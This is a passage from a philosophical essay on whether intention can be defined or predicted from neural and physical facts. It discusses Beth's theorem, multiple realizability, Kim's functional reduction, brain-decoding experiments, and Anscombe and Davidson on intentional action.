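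Showing that a term has no definition requires an argument about that particular term. Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019), in *Extending List's Levels*, give a simple one. The lower-level language has infinitely many basic sentences, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, and can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The higher-level language has a single basic sentence, F, which is true if and only if every P is true. The lower-level facts therefore determine whether F is true. But any lower-level sentence is finite, so it leaves out some P, say P₇₃. If the sentence is true when every P is true, it is still true when P₇₃ alone is false, because P₇₃ doesn't occur in it, whereas F is then false. So no lower-level sentence is equivalent to F.

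This case resembles that of the 300 units and has a similar remedy. If the lower-level language also allows general statements about the units, "all of them are on" defines F.

Arithmetic is an example with a richer vocabulary. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, takes it from the philosophers Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson. One can assign each sentence of arithmetic its own number, and the facts about addition, multiplication and so on determine which numbers belong to true sentences. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly those numbers. With such a formula, one could construct a sentence that is true if and only if its own number does not belong to a true sentence, which is a contradiction. Adding the word "true" to the language solves the problem for the old sentences, but the same proof applies to the expanded language.

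So a property really can be fixed by facts at one level and have no definition there. Nobody has proved anything comparable about intention.

### When being fixed implies being definable

The logician Evert Beth proved a surprising theorem in 1953 that counts against the idea that a system's properties can be determined by its parts without being definable in their terms. Butterfield complains that philosophers writing about supervenience have neglected it.

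Beth's theorem concerns two kinds of definability. Suppose a theory uses both lower-level and higher-level words. The theory defines the higher-level words implicitly if any two situations that fit the theory and agree on all the lower-level words also agree on the higher-level ones. Butterfield points out that implicit definability is supervenience, stated for whole worlds. The theory defines a higher-level word P explicitly if there is a formula in lower-level words that applies to exactly the same things as P in every situation that fits the theory. Explicit definability obviously implies implicit definability. Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", in which "all" ranges over things and not over their properties.

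The usual proof also shows where the definition comes from. It uses two copies of the theory, with every higher-level word in the second copy replaced by a new one, so that P becomes P*. Because the lower-level facts fix P, the two copies together imply that anything with P also has P*. The proof of this can use only finitely many premises, so Craig's interpolation theorem yields a formula containing only the words that the two copies share, which are the lower-level words. Given the first copy, P implies this formula, and given the second, the formula implies P*, so the formula is a lower-level definition of P.

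The theorem sets no limit on how long this definition may be. Butterfield says that if a definition may run to a billion pages or more, nobody can be very sure that there isn't one. The many people who find it obvious that no physical description could define the beauty of a painting or a thought about lunch may be right only about descriptions of manageable length.

Beth's theorem does not contradict the case of F, because no theory fits exactly the situations in which F is true when every P is true and false otherwise. Suppose there were such a theory, and add to it the sentences P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, together with "not F". No situation fits all of these sentences, since F is true when every P is. First-order logic is compact, which means that if no situation fits an infinite collection of sentences, then the collection has a finite part that no situation fits. But any finite part contains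 only finitely many of the added Ps. If we make those true and some other P false, then F is false as well, so this situation fits both the theory and the finite part. The theory therefore can't exist.

Beth's theorem does not make arithmetical truth definable either, for a related reason. Kurt Gödel's work implies that theories of arithmetic fit unintended structures as well as the ordinary numbers. If one counts these structures as possibilities, the facts stated in the language of arithmetic no longer determine which sentences "true" applies to. If one excludes them, as seems reasonable, no first-order theory fits exactly the possibilities that remain, so Beth's theorem does not apply.

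Hellman and Thompson used this to defend a physicalism without definitions. They argued that the scientifically possible structures should contain only the ordinary numbers, so that physical facts could fix everything else without defining it. Butterfield accepts their point about Gödel. He also accepts another response, which is to grant that the definitions exist but require more of a reduction, for instance that its definitions be short.

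### Whether a joint theory is too much to assume

Dewar and colleagues used Beth's theorem to find conditions under which supervenience does imply reducibility in List's framework. They assume that both levels use first-order languages, and add two conditions. The first, compatibility, is that any word the two languages share applies to the same things at both levels. The second, characterizability, is that some set of sentences in the combined vocabulary is true in exactly the permitted combinations of lower-level and higher-level worlds.

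If two combined worlds fit the joint theory and agree on everything at the lower level, they also agree at the higher level, because the supervenience function gives each lower-level world only one higher-level world. The joint theory therefore defines the higher-level words implicitly, and by Beth's theorem it also defines them explicitly. Every higher-level sentence then has a lower-level equivalent.

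Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that characterizability is a strong assumption for psychology and physics. It requires a joint theory that permits a combination of psychological and physical facts if and only if the combination is possible. They maintain that this is still different from assuming reducibility, since the joint theory need not consist of definitions. It could state general connections between mind and body without giving a physical equivalent for "intends".

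List replied that compatibility is undemanding but that characterizability comes close to assuming explicit laws linking the two vocabularies, which we often can't state. (Donald Davidson held that no strict laws link mental and physical descriptions, and anyone who agrees will doubt that the joint theory exists.)

Part of this reply fails, because characterizability requires only that a suitable set of sentences exists, and our failure to state them is weak evidence that they don't. But List is right that the condition is strong. If some theory captures the physical worlds, and every psychological word has a physical definition, then that theory plus the definitions is a joint theory of the required kind. So once we grant a theory of the physical worlds, a joint theory exists exactly when the definitions do. Someone who doubts that intention has a physical definition has the same grounds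 for doubting that a joint theory exists. The theorem is still useful, because someone might find evidence for a joint theory without looking for definitions.

### Emergence with reduction

In the 1970s and 1980s, many philosophers thought that mental properties were autonomous because physical facts fixed them but did not define them, except by infinitely long definitions. Some took this to be what emergence is. Butterfield disagrees. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel compared with that of the parts, and robust, meaning that it stays the same under various assumptions about the parts. He defines reduction as a derivation in Nagel's style, with definitions as the links. He argues that a system can show both emergence and reduction, or either without the other.

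Butterfield doesn't consider arithmetical truth novel, although it can't be defined in arithmetic. His cases of emergence with reduction are ones in which some quantity, such as the number of particles, goes to infinity. Behaviour that no finite collection shows exactly may then follow by strict deduction, and a large finite collection may come very close to it. On this view, intention could still be emergent even if someone discovered a neural definition of it.

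Butterfield also gives a physical example of how definability depends on vocabulary. Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of large collections of particles by measuring regions in the space of their possible states. For an isolated system in equilibrium, one can define the theory's basic concepts in terms of the particles' mechanics, provided the mechanics includes the mathematics needed to measure those regions. Hellman and Thompson imagined the mechanics without that mathematics, and presented the same concepts as fixed by the particles but not definable. Both claims can be correct because, as with the 300 units, each side allows a different amount of mathematics in a definition.

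### The argument from multiple realizability

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gives the best-known argument against reduction, which neither requires infinity nor denies that definitions exist. On his account, if a law of economics or psychology is that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations, reducing it to physics requires a physical law that P₁ situations bring about P₂ situations, and further laws that match S₁ with P₁ and S₂ with P₂.

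Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives good money out of circulation. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people can make with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. A physical description that covered all such exchanges would be, in Fodor's phrase, "wildly disjunctive", meaning a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or".

Fodor accepts that monetary exchanges have a physical description. If every exchange is a physical event, an immortal economist-physicist could go through all of them at the end of history and write down a physical predicate true of exactly those events. But Fodor denies that this predicate would name a natural kind, which for him is roughly a category that appears in laws. He also denies that its match with "monetary exchange" would be a law, because a law would have to cover every possible monetary system, including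 those nobody ever used. He thinks psychology is in the same position. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, he adds that if machines can have psychological states at all, machines made of almost anything could probably have the same ones.

The argument depends on the claim that joining two laws with "or" does not always produce another law. Fodor thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. It is also true that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but he does not think this is a law.

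Putnam's version is about explaining single events. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) describes Putnam's example of a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam explains this by the sizes and shapes of the peg and holes. He says that a description of every molecule would be a terrible explanation or none at all, since the molecules could have been different without affecting the result.

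Sober replies that an explanation can include more than somebody wants to hear and still explain. Being green would not explain why the peg fits, because colour has no effect on the fit, but the molecules do affect it. Cigarette smoke might contain one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other. "She smoked" would explain a case of lung cancer, but naming the carcinogen would also explain it, and might give a better idea of how likely the cancer was. General explanations cover more cases and detailed ones give more depth, and Sober thinks choosing between them is a matter of taste.

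Sober argues against Fodor by setting out the derivation that a reductionist would offer. Let P and Q be higher-level properties, where P has the lower-level forms A₁ to Aₙ and Q has the forms B₁ to Bₙ. It is a physical law that A₁ leads to B₁, that A₂ leads to B₂, and so on, so whatever has one of the As will have one of the Bs. Since having P is having one of the As, and having Q is having one of the Bs, whatever has P will have Q. Sober can't see why this derivation should fail to explain the higher-level law merely because it uses "or" many times. He also doubts that laws must avoid "or". The law that water at a certain pressure boils at any temperature above 100°C covers 101°C, 102°C and so on, and it seems to exclude "or" only because "above" is a convenient abbreviation.

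Butterfield calls Sober's refutation decisive. It succeeds against the claim that physics could never explain a higher-level law, at least where the list of forms is complete. The list for "going to recharge" has no obvious end, and if it really has none, the step from P to the As fails. Sober recognizes this, and says that someone who relies on it has changed the argument, which now depends on the list being endless rather than on there being several forms. If we just don't know all the members of the list, that makes no difference to what physics could explain in principle.

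Sober also distinguishes explaining a pattern from describing it. If someone asks what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, "each is a pineapple or a prime number" is not a serious answer. A long disjunction of physical descriptions may likewise fail to describe what all monetary exchanges have in common. Sober leaves this open because his reply to Fodor and Putnam concerns only explanation.

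Reductionists have two ways to make the disjunction less unwieldy. One is to reduce each form separately, with one definition for pain in humans and another for pain in octopuses. This leaves what the two have in common undefined. The other is to define a state functionally, by its typical causes and effects. Butterfield's example defines pain as having some physical property that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes aversive behaviour. This covers humans and octopuses in one line, much as "at least 150" covers 9 × 10⁸⁸ cases. He sees no conflict between such definitions and reduction. However, "aversive behaviour" is a behavioural-level term, so the definition is in terms of the parts only if someone can also define that phrase in those terms.

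### Three claims about intention

When people say that no one can define intention in neural terms, they could mean that no definition exists, that none is short enough to use, or that none would explain anything. The evidence for each of these claims is very different from the evidence for the others.

The claim that no definition exists is the hardest to support. If we consider only human beings, and distinguish the states of their brains and surroundings to finite precision within fixed limits, there are finitely many microstates. Supervenience then guarantees that the intention can be defined by listing the microstates in which the person has it, provided that each microstate determines whether the person has it. There might be no definition that covers every possible agent, whatever it is made of. But neither List's counting argument nor the variety of possible agents proves that none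 exists, because a finite formula in a richer lower-level vocabulary might cover them all.

The much safer claim is that nobody has a usable definition. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and if each could only be on or off, they would have about 10 to the power of 26 billion combinations, not counting the surroundings. No one will ever write out a list that long. But as the 300 units show, the length of the list doesn't prove that there is no short definition.

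The length of a definition has little to do with whether it explains anything. "Within three miles of the Eiffel Tower" is a short description, but as Fodor points out, no science has a law about things that people have moved there. Conversely, Sober's derivation could explain a law using extremely long definitions. A neural definition of the intention to catch a train might help explain why one person is walking to the station, but still be a poor way to describe what she has in common with other people walking there.

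The lack of a general definition also does not stop scientists from explaining single cases. Fodor thought that the main point of reduction was to find the physical mechanisms by which events come to follow higher-level laws, and that scientists could do this without finding a physical kind for every higher-level kind. Grey Walter could explain from Elsie's amplifiers and relays why it went back to the hutch. He had to know what recharging was and how that one machine worked, but he did not need a description of components that would fit every possible machine that recharges.

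## Knowing from neurons what is defined by behaviour

People learn what an intention is by dealing with other people, long before they learn about neurons. A scientist who already has that concept might then find out from the neurons alone that someone intends something, much as Grey Walter could explain Elsie's trips to the hutch from the robot's circuit.

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, describes how this could work, using genes as a simplified example. Biologists first define a gene by its job: a gene is whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring. They then look for the thing that does this job, which turns out to be DNA. Finally, they explain how DNA manages to do it. In general, the first step defines a higher-level property E like this:

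to have E is to have some lower-level property P such that C₁, …, Cₙ cause P, and P causes F₁, …, Fₘ.

The second step is to find the P that fits, called the realizer, and the third is to explain how P does what the definition requires. Different systems can have different realizers, so multiple realizability doesn't prevent this kind of explanation.

Finding DNA took years of laboratory work, but chemistry could not have produced the definition of a gene, which had to come from people who knew about inheritance. They had to decide which of their many beliefs about genes belonged in the definition. Kim thinks empirical knowledge influences such decisions, so the line between what belongs to a concept and what belongs to a theory is vague and can move.

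### What the neurons contribute

Kim applied the method to pain in a 2006 article, *Emergence*. He thinks it would be hopeless to derive a statement about pain directly from statements about neurons. The concept of pain connects pain with behaviour, and the brain comes in only because some state of it plays the part that the concept describes. If pain can be defined as in Butterfield's example, the derivation goes as follows:

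1. Jones is in neural state N.
2. In people like Jones, tissue damage causes N, and N causes aversive behaviour.
3. To be in pain is to be in some state that tissue damage causes and that causes aversive behaviour.
4. So Jones is in pain.

Line 3 is only a definition of "pain", so the argument's only assumptions about the world are in lines 1 and 2. Kim compares this with a shorter argument: Jones's C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) are active, anyone whose C-fibres are active is in pain, so Jones is in pain. That argument is also valid, but someone must already have observed that pain and C-fibre activity occur together. Kim calls this kind of prediction "inductive". He calls a prediction "theoretical" if it needs only lower-level facts and a definition.

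The second and third steps also require some knowledge of the behavioural level, because "aversive behaviour" is a behavioural term. Someone who starts from neurons alone has to recognize an arm movement as pulling away from something harmful. Recognizing the relevant behaviour is fairly easy for pain but much harder for the intention to catch a train, because the behaviour might be walking, running, phoning for a taxi or sitting still on a bench, depending on the time and place.

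A functional definition of intention also risks being circular. Suppose we define an intention to do something as a state that people usually enter by deciding to do it, and that usually leads them to do it when they believe the time has come. This definition relies on two other mental terms, "deciding" and "believe". The usual remedy is to define the mental terms together. We write down how decisions, beliefs and intentions affect one another, replace the three words with x, y and z, and say that a person has an intention if one of their states plays the role of z. The remaining terms refer only to surroundings, behaviour and causation.

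The method is easiest to follow in a machine whose builders chose the roles themselves. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, simulated a vehicle with an arm that moves among cubes, picks up paint from some and puts it on others. It learns what colour results when a given paint goes on a given cube, and uses this to produce the colours it is set to want. Its neural populations follow one equation:

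τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + Σ sᵢ(x,t) + ∫ ω(x − x′) σ(u(x′,t)) dx′

Here u is the activation at position x in a population, h is its resting level, the s terms are inputs from elsewhere, and τ sets how quickly u changes. The integral adds the influence of other positions in the same population, which excite x if they are near and inhibit it if they are distant. The function σ makes activation count only to the extent that it passes a threshold.

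This equation has no term for blue or for intention. According to Tekülve and Schöner, what a population represents depends on its connections to sensors and motors. One node stands for "blue" because it feeds into the blue region of a population that responds to hue. An "intention" node sets off a behaviour, and a partner node stands for the state of the world that would complete it. An engineer with an unlabelled wiring diagram could recover most of the labels by tracing the connections to the camera and the arm, but would need to know what it is to pursue something until one has it. Tekülve and Schöner knew this before they started, and borrowed their vocabulary from the philosopher John Searle. Whether such a node deserves the name "intention" depends on how much the word requires.

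### Whether the concept is enough

Kim's first step calls for a definition, and there is no definition of intention that everyone accepts. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that people can do without one. Their model is a puzzle about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. Readers can see this from a description that doesn't include what Smith knows, even though philosophers had tried for forty years to define knowledge without reaching agreement.

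Chalmers and Jackson make the same claim about ordinary truths concerning things like water and life. They start from a description with four parts:

- P, all the truths of microphysics, including its laws;
- Q, what it is like to be each conscious being at each moment;
- T, a statement that the world contains nothing more than P and Q require;
- I, a marker for who and when the reader is.

Let M be a truth such as "there is water in the Pacific". Chalmers and Jackson argue that anyone with the concepts in M could, in principle, work out by reflection alone that if PQTI is true then M is true. The microphysical facts yield the shapes, masses, movements and composition of large objects, which is only a change of scale. Together with Q, they also yield how those objects look and feel. From this, a person who has the concept of water can tell where the water is, much as readers can tell that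 Smith lacks knowledge. No human being could hold so much information, so they imagine a person with a supercomputer that stores P, a virtual-reality device that supplies the experiences in Q, and controls for zooming in on any region. This person could look around the ocean and see that it contained water.

Their argument leaves psychology aside. In a footnote they say they think truths about beliefs and similar states also follow, but they don't argue for this there. The extension to intention is fairly natural. With such a machine, one could watch Anna hurry towards the station, look up what she said at breakfast, and calculate what she would have done if the train had been cancelled. People judge others' intentions every day from much less evidence of this sort.

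Chalmers and Jackson were replying to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who had argued in 1999 that no such inference exists even for water. Block and Stalnaker imagined a woman who has never heard of molecules. Even with a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of water boiling, she couldn't deduce that water is boiling, since for all she knows the description is of another planet where a different liquid fills the seas. They also imagined "ghost heat", a nonphysical substance with the same effects as the motion of molecules. The truths of microphysics don't exclude it, so they don't establish that heat is only molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson reply that I specifies where the woman is and that T excludes ghost heat. These replies seem right, though they show how much the starting description has to contain besides physics.

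Block and Stalnaker's more serious objection is that when we reflect on what would count as water, we draw on general beliefs that we picked up from science and experience, such as that simple hypotheses tend to be true. If the inference depends on those beliefs, we aren't making it by reflection alone.

Chalmers and Jackson answer with a dilemma, using the belief that the world is fairly simple as an example. If we can still judge what would count as water in an imagined disorderly world, the belief doesn't justify our judgements, because it is false of that world. If we can't, the belief matters only for simple worlds, and a full description of such a world would let us work out that it is simple. Either way, we don't need to assume the belief beforehand. Experience may still have caused us to have our concept of water, but they distinguish this causal role from that of evidence.

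*Blocking the A Priori Passage* raises a different problem. It holds that the inference requires conditionals linking microphysics to the larger world, that the subject must somehow already have these conditionals, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot explain how without making their position trivial. The position would be trivial if having the concept of water simply meant being disposed to draw the right conclusions from any full description, because then everyone who had the concept could draw them by definition.

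The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on where to draw the line between a concept and background knowledge. Kim thinks that line is vague, and Chalmers and Jackson allow that many concepts are indeterminate. For example, when doctors found that several diseases caused what they called rheumatism, they kept the word for the whole syndrome, but they could just as reasonably have used it for the most common disease. The outcome makes little difference to whether we can know Anna's intentions, though. Block and Stalnaker's objection allows that someone with the concept of intention and an ordinary upbringing could tell from a full enough description that she intends to catch the train. The disagreement is about whether the upbringing supplies evidence or only the concept.

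### What an observer without the concept would miss

Suppose a scientist knows the state of every neuron in Anna's brain but has no concept of intention. Daniel Dennett imagined Martians in roughly this position. Kim mentions the lack of a concept as one reason why someone who knew everything about the parts might still be unable to predict a property of the whole.

The scientist may also be missing some ordinary facts. Many philosophers are externalists. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains, they hold that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the mind. If they are right, the neurons alone might not determine whether Anna's intention concerns a real train or a lifelike simulation that someone has wired into her brain. More physical information would fill this gap, which has nothing to do with concepts. So we should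 assume that the scientist also knows everything physical about Anna's surroundings and history.

She can now predict every step Anna takes. If intentions supervene on all these physical facts, every world that fits her description is one in which Anna intends to catch the train. Learning that Anna has this intention would not let her rule out any possibilities, so in that sense she is missing no information.

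David Lewis took this view of a picture made of a million light and dark dots. He thought the picture exists but is nothing over and above the dots, and that an inventory that left it out would still be complete. Kim is willing to go further. He considers three views of a property with many realizers: it is a genuine property in its own right, it is the long disjunction of its realizers, or there is no such property, only a concept that groups lower-level properties in a way that interests us. He rejects the first, at least for properties that are meant to be used in science, because he thinks such different realizers can't share laws. If he is right that there is only a concept, the scientist lacks a way of classifying facts she already has.

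That sounds right, but it understates the loss. Suppose she has complete records of a thousand people in the streets around a station. She could divide them into two groups by any rule she liked. But if she learns what it is to intend to catch a train by discussing fifty of them with somebody who has the concept, she doesn't get to choose how to classify the other 950. Apart from a few borderline cases, the records she already has determine who intends to catch a train, so she can classify people wrongly. She will also see that Anna and a man asleep on a bench with his alarm set both have this intention, although their brains and bodies are doing very different things.

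So before the lesson there was a truth about Anna that she did not know, but she could learn it without observing Anna again. Christian List would call it a higher-level fact, and Lewis would say it was nothing over and above the facts she already had. They could still agree on everything she knew before the lesson and could say after it. Calling it "only" a classification is misleading if that suggests she could choose the answer.

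### Decoding a choice between adding and subtracting

Actual neuroscientists have the opposite problem, since they know what intentions are but have very little of the neural information. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, tried to use brain scans to find out what people intended. Eight volunteers each lay in a scanner. On each trial the word "select" appeared, and the volunteer silently chose to add or subtract. After a delay of between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared. Two seconds later the screen showed the correct sum, the correct difference and two wrong answers, and the volunteer pressed a button to pick one.

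The researchers moved a small imaginary sphere through the brain images. At each position they trained a program on the patterns of activity inside the sphere during the delay, then tested it on scans not used in training. Accuracy was highest in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain near the midline, where the program identified the later choice 71% of the time. Guessing between the two options would be right 50% of the time.

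Haynes and colleagues took care to exclude simpler explanations. The answers appeared in random positions, so the volunteers could not prepare to press a particular button during the delay. The two choices produced different detailed spatial patterns in the region but about the same total activity, which suggests that neither was harder to prepare. Once the volunteers began calculating, decoding accuracy fell to chance in this region but rose above chance in an area further back, which had carried no usable information during the delay.

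The Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007) announced that scientists had "read" intentions from brain activity, but much of what the program appeared to read came from other sources. The researchers had told the volunteers to choose between adding and subtracting, so the task supplied the two possible answers. The instruction to choose and prepare was also the reason for thinking that the volunteers had any intention during the delay. If someone had daydreamed instead, the program would still have output "add" or "subtract". The researchers learned which of the two each person had intended from the button press, which came after the scans the program classified.

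The button presses could not show whether volunteers had chosen during the delay, as instructed, or only when the numbers appeared. The scans gave evidence about this. If everyone had waited for the numbers, the activity during the delay should have contained no information about the choice, and the program's accuracy should have stayed near 50%.

In Kim's terms, this is inductive prediction, because the program relies on an observed correlation between patterns and choices, like the one between C-fibres and pain. The pattern may realize the intention, but nobody showed that it causes people to add. It could come from something that accompanies the intention, such as silently repeating the word "plus".

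### Whether a decoder could correct a label

A program that learns what "intends to add" means from button presses can still be right on a trial where the button press is wrong. People sometimes press the wrong button or change their minds, but a program trained on many trials can find the right pattern even if a few of the labels are mistaken. Whether to believe the program over the label depends on how often each is wrong.

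Suppose the button press does not match what the person intended during the delay in 2% of trials, and that a program identifies the true intention 72% of the time. If their errors are independent, the program's answer will match the button press about 71% of the time, as in the experiment. Over 10,000 trials the two will differ 2,888 times, and the button press will be wrong in only 144 of those, or 5%. It is therefore sensible to trust the button press when this program's answer differs from it.

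Now suppose the program is right about the true intention 99% of the time. Its output will differ from the label in 296 of 10,000 trials. The label will be wrong in 198 of those, about two thirds, so the program could be used to correct the labels it was trained on.

It would be hard for the researchers to know that they had such a program. They would see it agree with the labels 97% of the time whether the labels or the program were wrong in the other 3%. To tell which, they would need other evidence, such as volunteers saying straight after a trial that they had pressed the wrong button. The best evidence would come from Kim's third step. If scientists knew how a pattern normally leads someone to add, and could see that on one trial the process ran as usual until the person's finger slipped, they would have good reason to say that she had intended to add, whichever button she pressed.

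Even a very accurate program might be reliable only in the conditions it was trained in. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, a brain-imaging study from 2023, tested this. Its programs could decode people's intentions in the context they were trained in, even when people had a different reason for choosing the same action, but they failed when the context changed. The study found only anecdotal to moderate evidence that context-independent information was absent, so there may be a pattern shared across contexts that scanners are too coarse to pick up. Still, nobody should use a program trained in one context to overrule what a person says or does in another.

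A program can therefore correct a label in a single case, but only because labels are right in most cases. If it disagreed with what people said and did nearly all the time, the natural conclusion would be that it was detecting something other than intentions. (The same problem arises for labels on the internal states of AI models.)

### Why consciousness may be different

A program might decode pain just as well, but that would not show whether pain is strongly emergent. Emergentists have always accepted that if a brain state has accompanied pain a thousand times, it will probably do so again. They deny that anyone could have worked out the first case from the neurons. So the success of Haynes and colleagues doesn't show that intentions are only weakly emergent. The better reason to think so is that intentions seem to be defined, at least in large part, by their function.

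Chalmers thinks consciousness has no such definition. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain would be in the position of Broad's archangel, unable to deduce what it is like to see red. He also finds it coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Since he accepts that brain states determine experiences in our world, he concludes that fundamental laws beyond those of physics link the two.

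Somebody could teach the concept of intention to the scientist who lacks it by pointing to what people do and what they would do in other circumstances, all of which is already in the physical records. It is much less clear that anything in the records would teach the colour-blind scientist what red looks like. The two scientists still resemble each other, and some philosophers treat them alike, saying that the colour-blind one also lacks only a new way of thinking about a fact she already knows.

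Kim sees the same contrast in engineering. We can design a machine that takes in information, draws inferences and uses them to guide what it does, but nobody knows how to begin designing one that feels pain, except by copying something that already does. Even then, we would be relying on induction to predict that the copy would feel pain too. Like Chalmers, Kim doubts that experiences have functional definitions. Functionalists disagree, and in 2006 Kim still called their view the orthodoxy about the mind.

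Block and Stalnaker defend a position between these. They suggest that a conscious state could be a brain state even if nobody could deduce this from the physical facts, and they say that identities don't have explanations. Chalmers and Jackson reply that someone who knew enough about DNA and inheritance could deduce that genes are DNA. If nobody could deduce that pain is a certain brain state, we would have to add that identity to the theory as an extra assumption, as Chalmers does with his fundamental laws. This is a good objection to the claim that such an identity explains pain the way chemistry explains water, but it doesn't show that the identity is false.

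This matters for intention if intending something requires being conscious. If it does, and Chalmers is right about consciousness, a scientist with the physical facts and the concept of intention could deduce that Anna is in a state that does everything an intention does, but could not deduce that she intends to catch the train.

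## What the word "intention" requires

Anna is hurrying because she intends to catch the six o'clock train. People would also say that she is walking with the intention of catching it, and that she is hurrying intentionally. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished these three uses: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. She denied that the word simply has three meanings. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, takes this to mean that an account of intention ought to explain how the three are related.

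Anscombe began with how people justify what they say. "I am going to fail this exam" can be a prediction or an expression of intention. A student who is predicting this will offer evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class, while one who intends to fail will say what is attractive about failing, perhaps that it will annoy her parents.

### One action under many descriptions

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who explains that he knocked a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump is giving a cause, not a reason for acting. "He killed my father" is a reason for killing someone, even though it also refers to a past event. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer, "I was not aware I was doing that."

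Whether people are aware of doing something depends on how the action is described. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. An action can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his own father unintentionally.

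Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a poison that has no noticeable effects until it is too late for a cure. The party chiefs who live in the house with their families control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that if these people die, good men will take power, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump.

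Many descriptions of what the man is doing are true. He is poisoning the household, and his arm is going up and down. His muscles are contracting, and certain substances are forming in his nerve fibres. His arm is casting a face-like shadow on a rockery, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm.

If we ask the man in Anscombe's example why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the cistern, and he is filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. Anscombe counts all of this as one action. Each answer describes it more widely and gives his intention in doing what the previous description mentioned. If we then ask why he is poisoning them, he may mention the good government he hopes will follow, which is an aim but not yet something he is doing.

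*Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, describes a man who is pumping. If we ask him why he is contracting those muscles or beating out that rhythm, he can reply that he didn't realize he was. The physiologist's account of his muscles and nerves describes the same event at the level of its components. It is true of what he does, but he is not acting intentionally under that description.

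Anscombe concluded that when we call an action intentional, we do not mention any extra feature it has at the time. Speaks thinks her argument works against the agent's internal physical features, since the same muscular movements could have filled a cistern with clean water. He doubts that it works against a different sort of feature, such as an intention to greet someone that causes an arm to wave.

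He also gives counterexamples to her test. Someone pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may make all ten intentionally but not know he has succeeded until he checks. People who deceive themselves act intentionally while being wrong about why. Conversely, a dizzy person may know without observation that he is falling and that dizziness is the reason, but he isn't falling intentionally. Speaks thinks a weaker principle from Kieran Setiya survives: anyone who acts intentionally is doing something they believe they are doing.

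The test doesn't have to involve speech. Anscombe pointed out that people ask why a cat is crouching and answer that it is stalking a bird, though the cat could never tell them. But for human beings, the ability to say why they are doing something is usually the best evidence of intention.

### Acting for a reason

A person can have a good reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. On Donald Davidson's 1963 account, Larry's desire for a haircut explains the trip only if that desire, together with his belief that Gus could provide one, caused him to go. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a primary reason.

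Some of Davidson's opponents held that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but nobody signals a turn intentionally without wanting or intending to signal one. Davidson replied that only the descriptions are logically connected. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but exposure to the sun is still a separate event that causes the burn.

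A reason can cause the action it recommends without the action being intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the intended victim to death. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains.

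The most promising repair for the climber's case is to consider what happens during the action as well as what causes it. A climber letting go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and he would do something else if he noticed a safety latch holding the rope to his hips. A hand that slackens from nerves doesn't adjust in these ways. Harry Frankfurt accordingly held that an agent has to guide the movement as it happens. For the shooting, one can require that events roughly follow the agent's plan, which they didn't, because the pigs were not part of it.

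Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the problem of deviant causal chains. Davidson despaired of finding one, though Ferrero, in *Intention*, thinks this did not threaten Davidson's view, because Davidson never expected to explain rational action in purely causal terms. The problem matters to anyone trying to explain intention in terms of neurons, because showing that a brain state causes the movement it represents does not show that the movement was intentional. The climber's brain state also caused the movement it represented, but he did not loosen his grip intentionally.

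### Settling on a plan

Davidson at first thought that we could explain intentional action without a separate mental state of intending. That is hard to maintain for intentions about the future. Someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for a desire and a belief to cause. By 1978 Davidson had accepted that intending is a separate state, and he identified it with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable.

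Michael Bratman objected that people often choose between options they consider equally good. Someone with one holiday a year might find Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally appealing and still settle on Daytona Beach. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) treats intentions as parts of plans and argues they are not just combinations of desires and beliefs.

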